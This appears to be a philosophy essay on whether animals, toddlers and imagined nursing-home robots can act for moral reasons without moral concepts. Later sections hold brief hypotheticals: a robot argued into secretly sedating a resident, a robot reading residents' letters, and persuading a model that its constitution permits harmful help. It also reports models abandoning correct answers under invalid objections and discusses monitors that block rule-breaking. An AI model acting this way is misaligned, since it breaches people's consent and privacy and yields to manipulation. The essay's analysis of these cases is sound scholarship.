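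The reply works against anyone who thinks that reflection frees us from the causes of our behaviour. But Rowlands argues mainly that reflection isn't *sufficient* for control, and thinks his reasons strongly suggest that it isn't necessary either. The second claim needs more support, because something can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire.

Reflection also seems to give people more modest control. A copy-editor makes mistakes for reasons she doesn't control, but she still catches many of the author's. Similarly, Marlow's judgements may have causes just as Myshkin's feelings do, but Marlow, unlike Myshkin, can notice that he is favouring a friend. As with Marta and Leo, though, this matters mainly for correcting one's concerns, so it gives little reason to deny that Myshkin's compassion is a moral motive on the many occasions when it doesn't need correcting.

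Hooley, in *Moral Animals?*, points out that someone could accept Rowlands's reply and conclude that human beings have no moral motives either. To avoid that conclusion, Rowlands offers his own account of moral motives. Myshkin's motives are moral only if he is sensitive to the features that make a situation good or bad, his responses are ones a correct moral theory would endorse, and a reliable mechanism produces them. The first condition excludes Denise, who is sensitive to her infallible machine rather than to what makes her acts right.

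### What the rats wanted

In another review, *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Pierce notes that animals are oddly absent from Rowlands's book. Whether any real animal is like Myshkin depends on what it responds to, and researchers have tested this most thoroughly with rats.

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published the best-known experiment in 2011, as *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*. They housed rats in pairs, then shut one of each pair in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam around it. The free rat could open the tube's door from outside. In daily one-hour sessions over twelve days, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to do so, compared with only 5 of 40 in the control groups, where, for example, the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When the researchers added a second tube containing chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually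 left some chocolate for their cagemates.

The control groups show that the free rats weren't just playing with the door. But a trapped rat may give off sounds and smells that another rat finds unpleasant, and the free rat may only have wanted them to stop. In that case, it was responding to a sign of its cagemate's distress rather than to the distress itself.

The free rats may also have wanted company. To check this, the researchers changed the arena so that the freed rat came out into a separate compartment, and the free rats still opened the door. Alan Silberberg and colleagues disputed this result in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014). In their experiments, rats learned to open the door only if doing so brought the two animals together. Rats that have learned to open a door for company may keep doing it out of habit when the company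 stops. In 2020, however, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported that rats learned to release a cagemate from a pool of water even when the two couldn't meet afterwards.

So the desire for company probably isn't the whole explanation. But none of these experiments clearly separates the trapped rat's need from the signs of it, as the radio in the reeds did in Owen's case. We would want to know whether the free rat would be just as content if its cagemate stayed in the tube but its sounds and smells stopped.

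The same question arises about animals with more complex minds. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, discusses chimpanzees that rush to the scene when another chimpanzee attacks an infant. They may be reacting only to the infant's scream, or they may understand, to some extent, that the attack has distressed the infant. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues, whose work he describes, think that apes have enough empathy to understand this but monkeys don't.

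### Sorell on the right kind of reason

Sorell, who debated the question with Rowlands in a series of short articles, doubts that animals act for the right kind of reason. He doesn't require them to put their reasons into words, and he allows that a person's reasons may be unconscious. But he thinks moral reasons concern well-being and have a force that many agents can recognise, not only the one in danger. We often can't tell from behaviour whether someone has such a reason. A man who drags somebody out of machine-gun fire may want to save his life, or he may be a hitman who wants to shoot the victim himself and collect the reward. Sorell also imagines a five-year-old whose scribbles happen to look like a proof in formal logic. If the child shows no understanding of logic, we have no reason to think he has proved anything.

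Sorell discusses a monkey that apparently refused food for twelve days because taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock. He suggests that the refusal would be evidence of a kind of solidarity if the monkey would have done the same for any other monkey. If the refusal depended on which monkey was in danger, or on which food was on offer, there might be another explanation.

Rats do badly on this test. In a later study, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Many people would do badly too. If a man would run into a fire for his neighbours but not for foreigners, his concern is flawed, but his neighbours' danger may still move him. The test therefore shows how far a concern extends better than it shows whether the concern is moral.

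Sorell also asks how Rowlands can rule out deflationary explanations, such as that animals help each other because they share genes. Shared genes would explain why a species evolved to care about its relatives, but its members could still really care. Evolution presumably helps explain why human parents love their children, and we still think they love them. To threaten Rowlands's view, an explanation has to give the animal a different motive, such as the desire for company.

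The comparison with the scribbling child is more worrying, because many of the most impressive cases are single episodes. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at a zoo in Illinois and lost consciousness. A gorilla called Binti Jua cradled him, growled at other gorillas that came near and carried him to the zoo staff. But Hooley mentions that the staff had used stuffed toys to teach her mothering skills, so perhaps she took the boy for another toy. We can learn little from one page of scribble, but if the child went on to write correct proofs of new theorems, we would change our minds, even if he couldn't explain them. Likewise, we would learn much more about Binti Jua by seeing how she helped in several different emergencies.

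### Helping at eighteen months

For *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put 24 eighteen-month-old children in ten situations in which an adult had trouble doing something. For example, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it, or he tried to put magazines into a cupboard with his hands full and bumped into the closed doors. In control versions, he threw the peg down on purpose or bumped into the cupboard while doing something else. The children got no reward or praise for helping.

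Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once. In six of the ten situations, they performed the helping action significantly more often when the adult needed help than in the control version. They also acted quickly, usually before he had said anything about the problem.

This is much better evidence of a response to another's need than the rats provide. A peg on the floor looks the same whether somebody dropped it or threw it there, so the children must have taken account of what the man was trying to do. And since he wasn't crying or in pain, they weren't just trying to stop an unpleasant noise. But his need was very small, and a child might like to see a job finished without caring whether the adult is happy or frustrated. The experiment shows that eighteen-month-olds can recognise another person's aim and are willing to help with it, but not that they care about his welfare as Owen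 cares about the girl.

### An argument for praising animals

Scarlett was a cat who rescued her five kittens from a burning building. She was so badly burned that she couldn't open her eyes, but when the fire brigade arrived she was still checking on the kittens, and then she collapsed. Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, compare her with a woman called Angel, who ran out of her burning house with two of her children and then went back for the third. Everyone would praise Angel. Borchert and Dewey think that those who accept the features view must praise Scarlett too. Their argument is roughly this:

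1. Someone deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. As Huck's case shows, she can do this without thinking that it is right.
3. It was right to rescue the kittens because they would otherwise have burned, and this is at least part of why Scarlett rescued them.
4. So Scarlett deserves at least some praise.

Arpaly would resist the third step, since she thinks an animal such as a dog can't grasp what makes acts right. Borchert and Dewey reply that an animal can respond to some of what matters morally without responding to all of it. After a car hit a dog on a busy road in Chile, another dog dragged it all the way off the road, when it could have left it in a quieter part. Even if dogs and cats know nothing about respect, they can surely respond to pain. An animal that understands less could then still deserve praise, but for fewer things.

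That is a good answer to Arpaly, but it doesn't establish the third step. Borchert and Dewey dismiss the idea that Scarlett acted on instinct, because instinctive behaviour in the psychologist's sense is stereotyped and a fire was a new and complex situation. But mother cats quite often carry their kittens away from a disturbed nest, so some of what she did may have been less new than it looks. Her burns show how strong her motive was, but not whether she wanted the kittens to be safe or just wanted them back beside her.

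Borchert and Dewey recommend choosing the explanation that makes an animal's behaviour most rational, given the limits of its mind. This may be a sensible method, but it doesn't settle whether Scarlett wanted her kittens safe or wanted them beside her, because fetching them was equally rational either way.

If the third step is true of some animal, though perhaps not of Scarlett, a supporter of the features view can accept that the animal deserves praise. Borchert and Dewey make this easier to accept by distinguishing being *worthy* of praise from being someone we ought to praise. We may correctly judge that a friend's partner treats her unfairly even when it isn't our place to interfere. Similarly, Scarlett may be worthy of admiration even if there is no point in congratulating her.

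Anyone who accepts this has to consider whether animals can also deserve blame. A lion that takes over a pride may kill his rival's cubs, and few people think he is to blame. Borchert and Dewey reply that it is often unclear what a wild animal ought to do, since a wolf that stopped killing deer would starve. This reply is plausible for the wolf but much less so for the lion, who doesn't need to kill the cubs to survive.

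The alternative is to add a condition that animals can't meet to the account of when humans deserve praise. Borchert and Dewey argue that any condition strong enough to exclude animals will also exclude people like Huck. If praise requires a person to think of her act as right, Huck deserves none. If it requires her to have reflected on, and approved of, the part of her mind that produced the act, he still deserves none, because he disapproves of his concern for Jim. Hardly anyone else would deserve praise either, since few people have ever reflected in this way.

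But one could require only that a person *possess* moral concepts, whether or not she uses them. Huck and Owen meet this condition and Scarlett presumably doesn't, so one can consistently praise them and not her. It is hard, though, to explain why the condition should matter. Semler's point about unfair demands is a good reason not to blame Scarlett for the kittens she might have left behind, but praising her for the ones she rescued doesn't demand anything of her.

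### Moral action without praise or blame

Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, agrees with Rowlands that animals can act morally without deserving praise or blame, but for a different reason. Rowlands thinks moral motives don't require control, while Schrynemakers thinks they do and that animals have that control. She relies on a theory of free will called *agent causation*, on which a free agent starts an action herself and nothing that happened beforehand makes her do it. The agent can do this unconsciously, as people do when they choose their exact path home or how to swing a bat at a ball.

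Schrynemakers describes the dog in Chile as afraid of the traffic and perhaps also concerned about the injured dog. On this account, it unconsciously selected concern over fear when it persisted with the rescue, and it could at least have given up sooner. If so, it had enough control to act morally. But it couldn't recognise its reasons as reasons or choose consciously between them. Schrynemakers thinks praise and blame require this further ability, which probably only humans have.

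Agent causation is very controversial, and we couldn't tell by watching the dog whether it chose between its motives, because it would have behaved the same way if its concern had simply been stronger than its fear. Schrynemakers also has to explain what the further ability contributes. Huck has it, but he didn't consciously choose to act on his concern for Jim. If praise requires a conscious choice, he deserves none. If it requires only the ability to make one, we need to know why an ability that played no part in the lie should affect the credit he gets for it.

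Musschenga answers that people are responsible for their habits because they can deliberately stop themselves, as a man who habitually interrupts his wife could. Animals can break off a habit too, but not deliberately, so Musschenga thinks they aren't responsible. This explains well why we blame the man, but much less well why we praise Huck. Huck did deliberately try to stop protecting Jim when he set off in the canoe, and we admire him because he failed.

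Delon doubts that Rowlands can hold that animals are moral but not responsible. If unreflective concern is enough for a moral motive, then on theories like Arpaly's it is also enough for responsibility. If responsibility requires more, an animal's motive may be "moral" only in a weaker sense than the word suggests. Delon is inclined to judge an animal's conduct as, say, brave or foolish without holding the animal accountable to us. That is close to what Borchert and Dewey mean when they call animals praiseworthy. Borchert and Dewey call such animals moral agents, while Rowlands calls them moral subjects, so the disagreement is partly about words.

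### Children who have not yet learned right from wrong

Rowlands treats moral agency as a matter of degree. According to Hooley, Rowlands thinks that people are moral agents to the extent that they understand what they are doing, its likely consequences and how to evaluate those consequences. A child is therefore less of a moral agent than an adult. Wisnewski isn't convinced that understanding explains responsibility, since we sometimes hold people responsible for things they didn't understand or intend.

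Rowlands argues that a motive can be moral even in someone who isn't responsible. His example is two ten-year-old English boys who abducted, tortured and murdered a small child in 1993. He thinks that they were too young to be responsible but that their motives were clearly evil. Delon replies that a court did hold them responsible, presumably in part because of their motives. In any case, ten-year-olds have moral concepts, so the example isn't evidence about beings that lack them.

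Toddlers are a better test. Semler doesn't count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. But unlike the boy she describes, who shared his toys to get more playtime, the children who picked up the peg got nothing for it, so we can't dismiss their help as self-interest. If it wasn't moral action, either they didn't really care about the man or moral action requires the concepts they lacked.

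Suppose a girl picks up a peg that a man has dropped, once at eighteen months and again at three, when she can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Both times she does it because he is struggling and she wants to help him. If moral agency requires moral concepts, only the second act can be the act of a moral agent, although the same concern produced both. Semler could reply that at three the girl is able to see that she ought to help, and that this changes what we can expect of her. That seems right, but a change in what we can expect of her doesn't make her help any kinder.

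Delon points out that our responses to children are partly meant to turn them into responsible people, so the fact that we praise toddlers doesn't show that they deserve credit. A father who says "well done" when his daughter hands back a peg may be teaching her to help, whether or not she has earned the praise.

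## Artificial agents that act well without moral concepts

We have to guess what moved an elephant or a toddler, but we can stipulate what moves an imaginary machine. Suppose two robots, Fern and Vera, work alternate nights in a nursing home. Fern keeps track of who is injured, who needs something and who has consented to what, and these facts determine what it does. Nothing in Fern represents right, wrong or duty. Vera gathers the same facts but uses them to calculate which of its possible actions is right, and then does the action it calculates to be right.

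So far the two robots have behaved identically. If a resident falls, the robot on duty goes to him at once and leaves his neighbour waiting for her newspaper. When Mr Hale refuses a sedative that would give everybody a quieter night, neither Fern nor Vera slips it into his tea.

Fern may not be able to do all this without moral concepts. It can recognise an injury by working out what has happened to somebody's body, but consent is harder to recognise. If Mr Hale nods because a nurse is glaring at him, or because he thinks the pill is an aspirin, he hasn't really consented. Fern could check that he was awake, informed and free from pressure. But a little pressure is often harmless, and it is hard to judge how much is too much without some idea of what people are entitled to. Fern may therefore recognise consent less reliably than injuries, for the same reason that a being without moral concepts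 would find promises harder to understand than pain. We will assume that its makers found a description of consent that works for the cases that come up in the home.

### What each view says about the robots

On every view of moral worth, only agents can earn credit for what they do, so a robot that can't act for reasons earns none. Let's assume for now that Fern and Vera can act for reasons.

On the rightness view, Fern earns no credit, because it neither believes that it is acting rightly nor tries to. Vera comes closer by calculating a verdict, but Sliwa requires a concern for doing right as well as knowledge. Vera must therefore want to do what is right, and the label it attaches to actions must mean "right". If the label marks whatever the manager would approve of, Vera is more like an employee who wants to please the boss.

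Vera also got its way of reaching verdicts from its makers. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a "moral decision machine" that can respond to moral reasons but isn't responsible for what it does, because it relies on moral deference, taking its moral judgements from somebody else. Sliwa can't object to deference as such, since she thinks that people like Priya earn credit by following good advice. But Priya chose to consult her aunt, whereas Vera didn't choose its makers. Children don't choose their parents either, but they can later question what their parents taught them, so whether Vera deserves credit depends largely on whether it can do the same.

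The features view reverses the ranking. Fern helps the man who fell because he is hurt, which is what makes it right to help him, so Fern earns credit if it can be said to care about him. Vera acts on the verdict that helping is right, so it earns no credit if the necessity claim is true. Anyone who accepts only the sufficiency claim can credit both robots.

The intermediate views disagree about the two robots. Singh would exclude Fern, which can't take anything to be a sufficient moral reason. He might not be satisfied with Vera either, because its reason for acting is the verdict itself. Cunningham could credit Fern if it knows how to respond to injuries, for instance by helping somebody who has stopped breathing before treating a grazed knuckle. Lorentzon would credit neither robot, because Fern has no moral concept with which to recognise the force of its reasons, and Vera, which has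 the concept, doesn't care about what makes its acts right.

### Himma on knowing right from wrong

Kenneth Himma sets out the traditional case against Fern. On the view he describes, two capacities are necessary for moral agency and together sufficient for it. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that one is the direct cause of one's behaviour. If somebody injects a man with a drug that puts him in an uncontrollable rage, he hasn't freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

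- understanding concepts such as good, bad, obligatory, wrong and permissible;
- grasping basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- identifying the facts that make a principle relevant, for example that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head;
- applying the principles correctly to clear cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

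Before asking whether a machine needs moral knowledge, we can ask whether it can choose freely. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that it may be able to, even if its program determines what it does. On his view, something has free will if it acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and does what it does because of those states. A competent adult who signs a contract meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't. To test whether a machine meets them, List would ask whether treating it as an agent that makes choices best explains its behaviour. He doesn't require its algorithms to be random or its behaviour to be unpredictable. Philosophers who think that free will is incompatible with determinism will not accept all of this, but many of them doubt that humans have free will in List's sense either, if the world is deterministic.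 So free choice doesn't clearly separate either robot from us.

Himma's requirement that moral agents know right from wrong does exclude Fern. Fern can spot the loaded gun, because it keeps track of who is in danger, but that is only one of the four abilities this knowledge involves, and Fern lacks the rest. Himma therefore requires (c) moral concepts and (b) a general capacity to judge, but not (a) knowledge that each particular act is right.

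Himma supports the knowledge requirement by pointing out that we don't punish people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do. That is a good reason not to blame Fern for a terrible mistake. As with the cat Scarlett, though, it is a much weaker reason to deny Fern credit for helping somebody.

Himma also thinks that these capacities presuppose consciousness, because it is irrational to praise or censure a being that can't feel pride or shame. Semler replies that this confuses the purpose of praise with what makes somebody praiseworthy. If we congratulate people to make them happy, there is no point in congratulating an unconscious machine, but it may still deserve the credit. We praise the dead, who no longer feel proud, but they were conscious when they acted, so the comparison shows only that a being can deserve praise without being able to enjoy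 it.

### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler imagines philosophers and engineers working together to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except *phenomenal* consciousness, so there would be nothing it is like to be the robot. It would not feel pain, or see red as we do. It can still have *access* consciousness, which means that information is available to it for memory and reasoning. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs this. She then asks whether the robot could have each of the four capacities she thinks moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

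Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. On a popular account, this is a desire because of how it combines with her beliefs to produce action, and no particular feeling is needed. Thea wants the marker only as a means, but Semler thinks her underlying desire to share what she knows doesn't require a particular feeling either. It is less obvious, though, that a being could want anything for its own sake if it had never felt pleased or disappointed.

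Moral concepts seem harder to acquire without feelings. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp what "wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but he thinks she can't grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or happy. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept red and can learn how colours affect other people. Similarly, a robot that feels no pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Humans, too, think about other people's pain without feeling it.

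Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer way on which nobody would get hurt. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, treat it as a reason against the short way, and take the longer way because of it. Semler thinks none of these steps requires a feeling. People often notice that something matters morally because they feel it, but they can also learn it from a written description.

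For moral understanding, Semler uses Alison Hills's list of abilities, all of which are abilities to reason. Some philosophers think that understanding also requires *affective* empathy (feeling what another person feels), not just *cognitive* empathy (knowing what she feels). Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what it is like to be an octopus. Someone who has been sad also can't infer from that what depression is like, and may annoy a depressed friend by claiming that she can.

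But all of these people have felt something, and the robot has felt nothing. A person who knows what a headache is like may be able to use that experience to imagine what an octopus feels, which a being with no experience at all could not do. Semler grants that her claim is partly speculative, since no such being exists. She thinks her opponents now have to explain what a minimum of experience would add. That is reasonable, but if they couldn't explain it, that wouldn't show that experience adds nothing.

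If she is right, Fern fails to be a moral agent because it lacks moral concepts, not because it lacks feelings. Becoming conscious wouldn't make it a moral agent, since it would then be in the same position as a toddler. Vera may have the concepts but could still lack the required understanding, like a person who follows a moral rulebook without knowing the reasons for its rules. Semler's robot would have to explain its verdicts and extend them to new cases.

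### Tracking approval

Semler also examined real AI systems in her doctoral thesis, which she finished in January 2025. She concluded that they had no mental states and so weren't agents, and that they would fall well short of moral agency even if they were.

Much of Semler's argument concerns how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, much of which is false or vile. To improve its answers, people rank some of them by criteria such as accuracy and harmfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Semler points out that if people had ranked sexist answers highly, ChatGPT would have given sexist answers. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. She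 says the system at best tracks human judgements about its answers, so it tracks what makes those answers right only indirectly.

On this account, ChatGPT responds to something like approval, whereas our robots respond to injuries (Fern) and verdicts about rightness (Vera). Semler makes a similar point about simpler machines such as robotic vacuum cleaners, which avoid bumping into people in the same way they avoid chair legs. Butlin proposes that some systems act for reasons without having desires, because they work out which sequence of actions will bring them the most reward. Semler replies that even if they do, their reason is the reward, which isn't a moral reason.

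But how a system acquired its dispositions doesn't settle what it now responds to. Evolution favoured parents whose children survived to have children of their own, but parents don't love their children for the sake of reproduction. Likewise, people's approval may have shaped a language model without being what the model now tracks. If people reliably preferred answers that protected users from harm, training might have produced a model that represents harm and avoids it. Semler compares ChatGPT with children, who also learn to behave partly from praise and scolding, but she thinks children differ because they later learn to reflect on moral principles. On the features view, moral agency doesn't require such reflection, so this difference wouldn't disqualify ChatGPT.

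Her evidence is also old by the field's standards. She cites experiments in which language models from 2024 or earlier dropped correct answers when a user raised invalid objections. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) say that newer systems can pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases and reason coherently from general commitments to particular situations. But they don't believe that current systems have the capacities a person needs to be a full member of a just society.

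### Whether a machine could care

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks that both robots lack something more basic than concepts. In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a human being but has no experiences. A *moral* zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and sometimes betray its friends, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as partial zombies of this kind, because they do some of what moral agents do and feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

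1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must be moved by something that matters to it.
2. Things matter only to beings that can value them.
3. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The strain in the person's arms isn't a *reason* for the robot, she says, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is just following an instruction. A zombie might step off somebody's foot when asked to, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear that it is responding to the reason that person gave. When people think about hurting someone, they remember what being hurt is like and flinch. Véliz describes this as an internal moral laboratory in which people try out the effects of their actions.

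Véliz draws on Arpaly's account of praise, but Arpaly's later work with Schroeder counts against the third premise. According to that work, a severely depressed woman can care about her friends while feeling very little. Véliz could answer that the woman has felt things before and probably will again. Her case shows that a person can care without feeling much at the time, but not that a being could care without ever having felt anything.

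Semler replies that a machine without consciousness can still desire that other people are well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. She adds that if only the prospect of pleasure or pain could motivate anyone, every action would be self-interested, which most philosophers deny. Véliz can answer this second point by saying that we are moved by the thought of *other people's* pain and need our own experience only to appreciate it. Semler's first point is better, but it assumes that something without feelings can have desires, which Véliz denies. They disagree mainly about what a desire is. Fern could want residents to be safe if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, but not if wanting requires being able to feel.

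Even if Fern does want this, it may not fully grasp what makes its acts right. Fern can know that Mr Hale is in pain, how badly he wants it to stop and what he would give up to stop it. But it can't know how the pain feels, which is presumably a large part of what makes the pain bad. Fern would then be a little like a colour-blind driver who always stops at red lights because he knows which lamp is on. He responds to the right thing but doesn't see its colour. Arpaly and Schroeder could give Fern partial credit.

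Véliz also argues that algorithms respond only to *proxies*, things that usually go along with what matters. A robot programmed never to make anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case that nobody had thought of. This is a strong objection to a robot that responds to tears, but not to Fern, which represents injuries and not just the signs of them. It still raises the question of how engineers could know that they had built Fern and not a robot with a very long list of proxies.

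Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a similar point about rules. According to Semler, they argue that nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. They also suggest that moral judgement may need to have a felt quality. In her thesis, Semler adds that they think machines can't act for the right reasons, and that morality sometimes requires the right intentions. She answers that the problem with rules concerns how engineers program machines, not consciousness, and that a machine could deliberate much as people do, without following a rulebook. This is a good reply, especially since most modern AI systems learn from examples rather than from rules written out by engineers. But Purves and his colleagues could still argue that a machine could reach the right decisions without having the right intentions.

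Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that machines that feel nothing could still have right intentions. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens must be able to act *from* principles of justice and not merely *in accordance with* them. Someone who obeys fair rules only while they suit him does the second but not the first. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the problem with such a person is that he would defect if it became convenient, not that he lacks a warm feeling about justice. On their view, then, a machine acts from the principles if it would stick to them across a wide range of circumstances. They would test this by, for example, giving a system a vote, first as part of a majority and then as part of a minority, to see whether it applied the same principles when they no longer served its interests. Researchers might also look inside the system to see whether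 the principles affect what it does.

This test would catch someone who is biding his time, but it can't establish moral worth, since Arpaly's grocer in the world of the invisible hand would pass it while thinking only of his profits. Looking inside the machine might expose a motive like his. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask who counts as a person in politics, where we don't inspect each other's motives very closely, so reliability may be enough for their purposes.

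Véliz also has a practical worry that if people blame algorithms for the harm they do, the companies that design and use them may escape responsibility. She mentions algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It would be absurd to blame the algorithm and excuse the college. But this is a reason to hold the college responsible, whether or not the algorithm is an agent. An employer who orders an employee to cheat vulnerable people is to blame even though the employee is a moral agent too.

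### Floridi and Sanders's broader definition

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a machine could be a moral agent without free will or mental states, which they called "mind-less morality". On their account, as Véliz explains it, something is morally *accountable* if it is the source of an action that causes moral good or evil. To be morally *responsible* as well, it must have the right intentional states. They think people who deny that machines can be moral agents have confused accountability with responsibility.

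By this definition, both Fern and Vera are moral agents, and we don't need to know what either of them represents. A simple machine that dispenses pills without supervision and gives somebody a fatal dose is presumably one too. Véliz objects that the independence Floridi and Sanders require, the ability to change state without directly responding to an interaction, has no bearing on moral agency, since tornadoes also move without human help. She also thinks it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent unless we can hold it responsible. Semler complains more generally that such definitions revise the concept of moral agency, and she prefers stricter ones.

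Véliz's second objection is too strong if Semler is right that there are deontic agents, who aren't responsible for the wrongs they do. The broader definition falls short because it doesn't mention reasons. It could help an investigator trace a death to the pill machine and switch the machine off, but we can't use it to determine whether Fern does right for the right reasons, which is the question in the dispute about moral concepts.

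James Moor's classification, which Véliz also discusses, is more useful here. An *ethical impact* agent merely has effects that matter morally. An *implicit* ethical agent has safe or decent behaviour built into it, as a cash machine does. An *explicit* one can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them, and a *full* one also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Vera seems to be an explicit agent, and Semler's robot would fall between an explicit agent and a full one. Véliz denies that an agent can be explicit without being full, since she thinks that nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without being able to feel. Fern is hard to classify because it works out for itself what people need, which a cash machine can't do, but doesn't recognise any of its problems as ethical.

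### The misleading teacher visits the nursing home

Fern and Vera have behaved identically so far, but the clever teacher who misled Diana and not Deirdre would soon make them act differently. Suppose he argues that a resident who keeps his neighbours awake loses his right to refuse a sedative. If Vera can't find the mistake, its verdict changes, and that night it drugs Mr Hale's tea. Fern doesn't, because it has no representation of rights for the argument to affect, and it still represents Mr Hale as not having consented.

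The teacher would need a different approach for Fern, such as telling it that Mr Hale signed a consent form that morning or that the pill is a vitamin. Fern is immune to bad moral arguments but can still be deceived about the facts, so somebody who wants to misuse it will lie to it.

Fern also can't be persuaded by good moral arguments. Suppose its makers never thought about privacy, and Fern reads the residents' letters at night to find out what they need. No one is injured, and no one has refused, because no one knows about it. Mr Hale's daughter finds out and tries to explain that reading her father's letters is wrong even if he never learns of it and gets better care as a result. Vera could understand this and stop. Fern would stop reading his letters if the daughter told it that he refused, but it would go on reading everyone else's. Its makers would have to change Fern, and they might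 not hear about the problem for years.

It may be possible to make Vera less gullible. A sensible person who hears a neat argument for doing something dreadful suspects the argument, even if she can't say what is wrong with it. Vera could likewise reject a conclusion that conflicts with nearly everything else it judges to be right. But this would also make it slower to accept good arguments. The case for abolishing slavery, for example, would have conflicted with nearly everything an ordinary lord in ancient Sumer thought about how to live.

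Engineers might instead combine the two designs, so that the robot responds to moral arguments but Fern's concerns can override its conclusions. Huckleberry Finn was like this on the raft, when his feelings kept him from acting on his conscience. This works well if the concerns are good, but if they are bad, as Schmuck Finn's were, the override also blocks arguments that might have corrected them.

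A robot that could tell good moral arguments from bad ones would need more than either design provides. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that for a machine to have its own ethics, rather than one its designers imposed, it would have to work out which moral principles to follow, intend to do what is right by them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu defines all three capacities by what a system can do, and leaves open whether moral agency or responsibility also requires consciousness. Fern has no principles to revise. Vera intends to do what is right, but if it can't revise the method its makers gave it, it doesn't have its own ethics either.

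Lu illustrates the difference with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to massive calculation and human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo later found new strategies in Go, which professional players began to study. Lu suggests that we might similarly have to credit a machine with its own morality if it responded well to new moral problems in ways that people could learn from. The comparison is helpful, but it is much easier to tell who has won a game of Go than who has won a moral argument. If a machine came up with a surprising moral principle, people might not be able to tell whether it resembled AlphaGo or the misleading teacher.

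Lu thinks that current language models lack the first of the three capacities, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't work out which principles they should follow. Perhaps they can't, but the way they produce sentences doesn't show it. By Lu's own standard, we should look at what a system can do, not how it does it. The requirement is also demanding for humans. Most people take their principles from their parents and neighbours and never derive them, yet hardly anyone would say that they have no ethics of their own.

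### What developers aim for

Anyone who trains an AI system has to decide how far argument should be able to change its behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models bears directly on this decision. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, it describes the model's character, values and aims, and goes far beyond a list of permitted and forbidden actions. It is meant to give the model a general sense of what it is and what it ought to value.

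A model trained on such a document could turn out like Fern or like Vera. It might give weight to people's safety and consent directly, having used the document only to learn to do so. Or it might check before each answer whether the constitution permits it. Someone seeking help with something harmful could then try to persuade the model that the constitution, properly understood, permits that help.

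Developers can also add a separate safeguard that checks what a system is about to do and blocks actions that break the rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that such monitoring could help a machine without feelings stay committed to its principles. It would protect Mr Hale from Vera on the night of the teacher's visit, provided that the teacher couldn't persuade the safeguard as well. But a safeguard can improve a machine's conduct without improving its claim to moral worth, just as we wouldn't normally give a man credit for sparing his neighbour if his friends had to hold him back.

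The method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT is harder to classify. The criteria that Semler mentions, accuracy and harmfulness, are close to the features Fern tracks. But each rater had to combine them into a single ranking, and the language model learned from a score. That score is more like one of Vera's verdicts, except that it indicates which answer people would prefer, not which answer is right.

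## What tests of language models show

Language models differ from Fern, the robot with no moral concepts, in that they use moral words fluently. If we ask one whether the night staff may slip a sedative into Mr Hale's tea, it will almost certainly advise against it and mention consent and dignity. This doesn't prove that the model has those concepts. We stipulated that Fern keeps track of consent and that consent affects what it does, but with a real model we have to test both. It might not notice that Mr Hale had never agreed to the sedative unless somebody pointed it out, or it might notice and put the sedative in his tea anyway.

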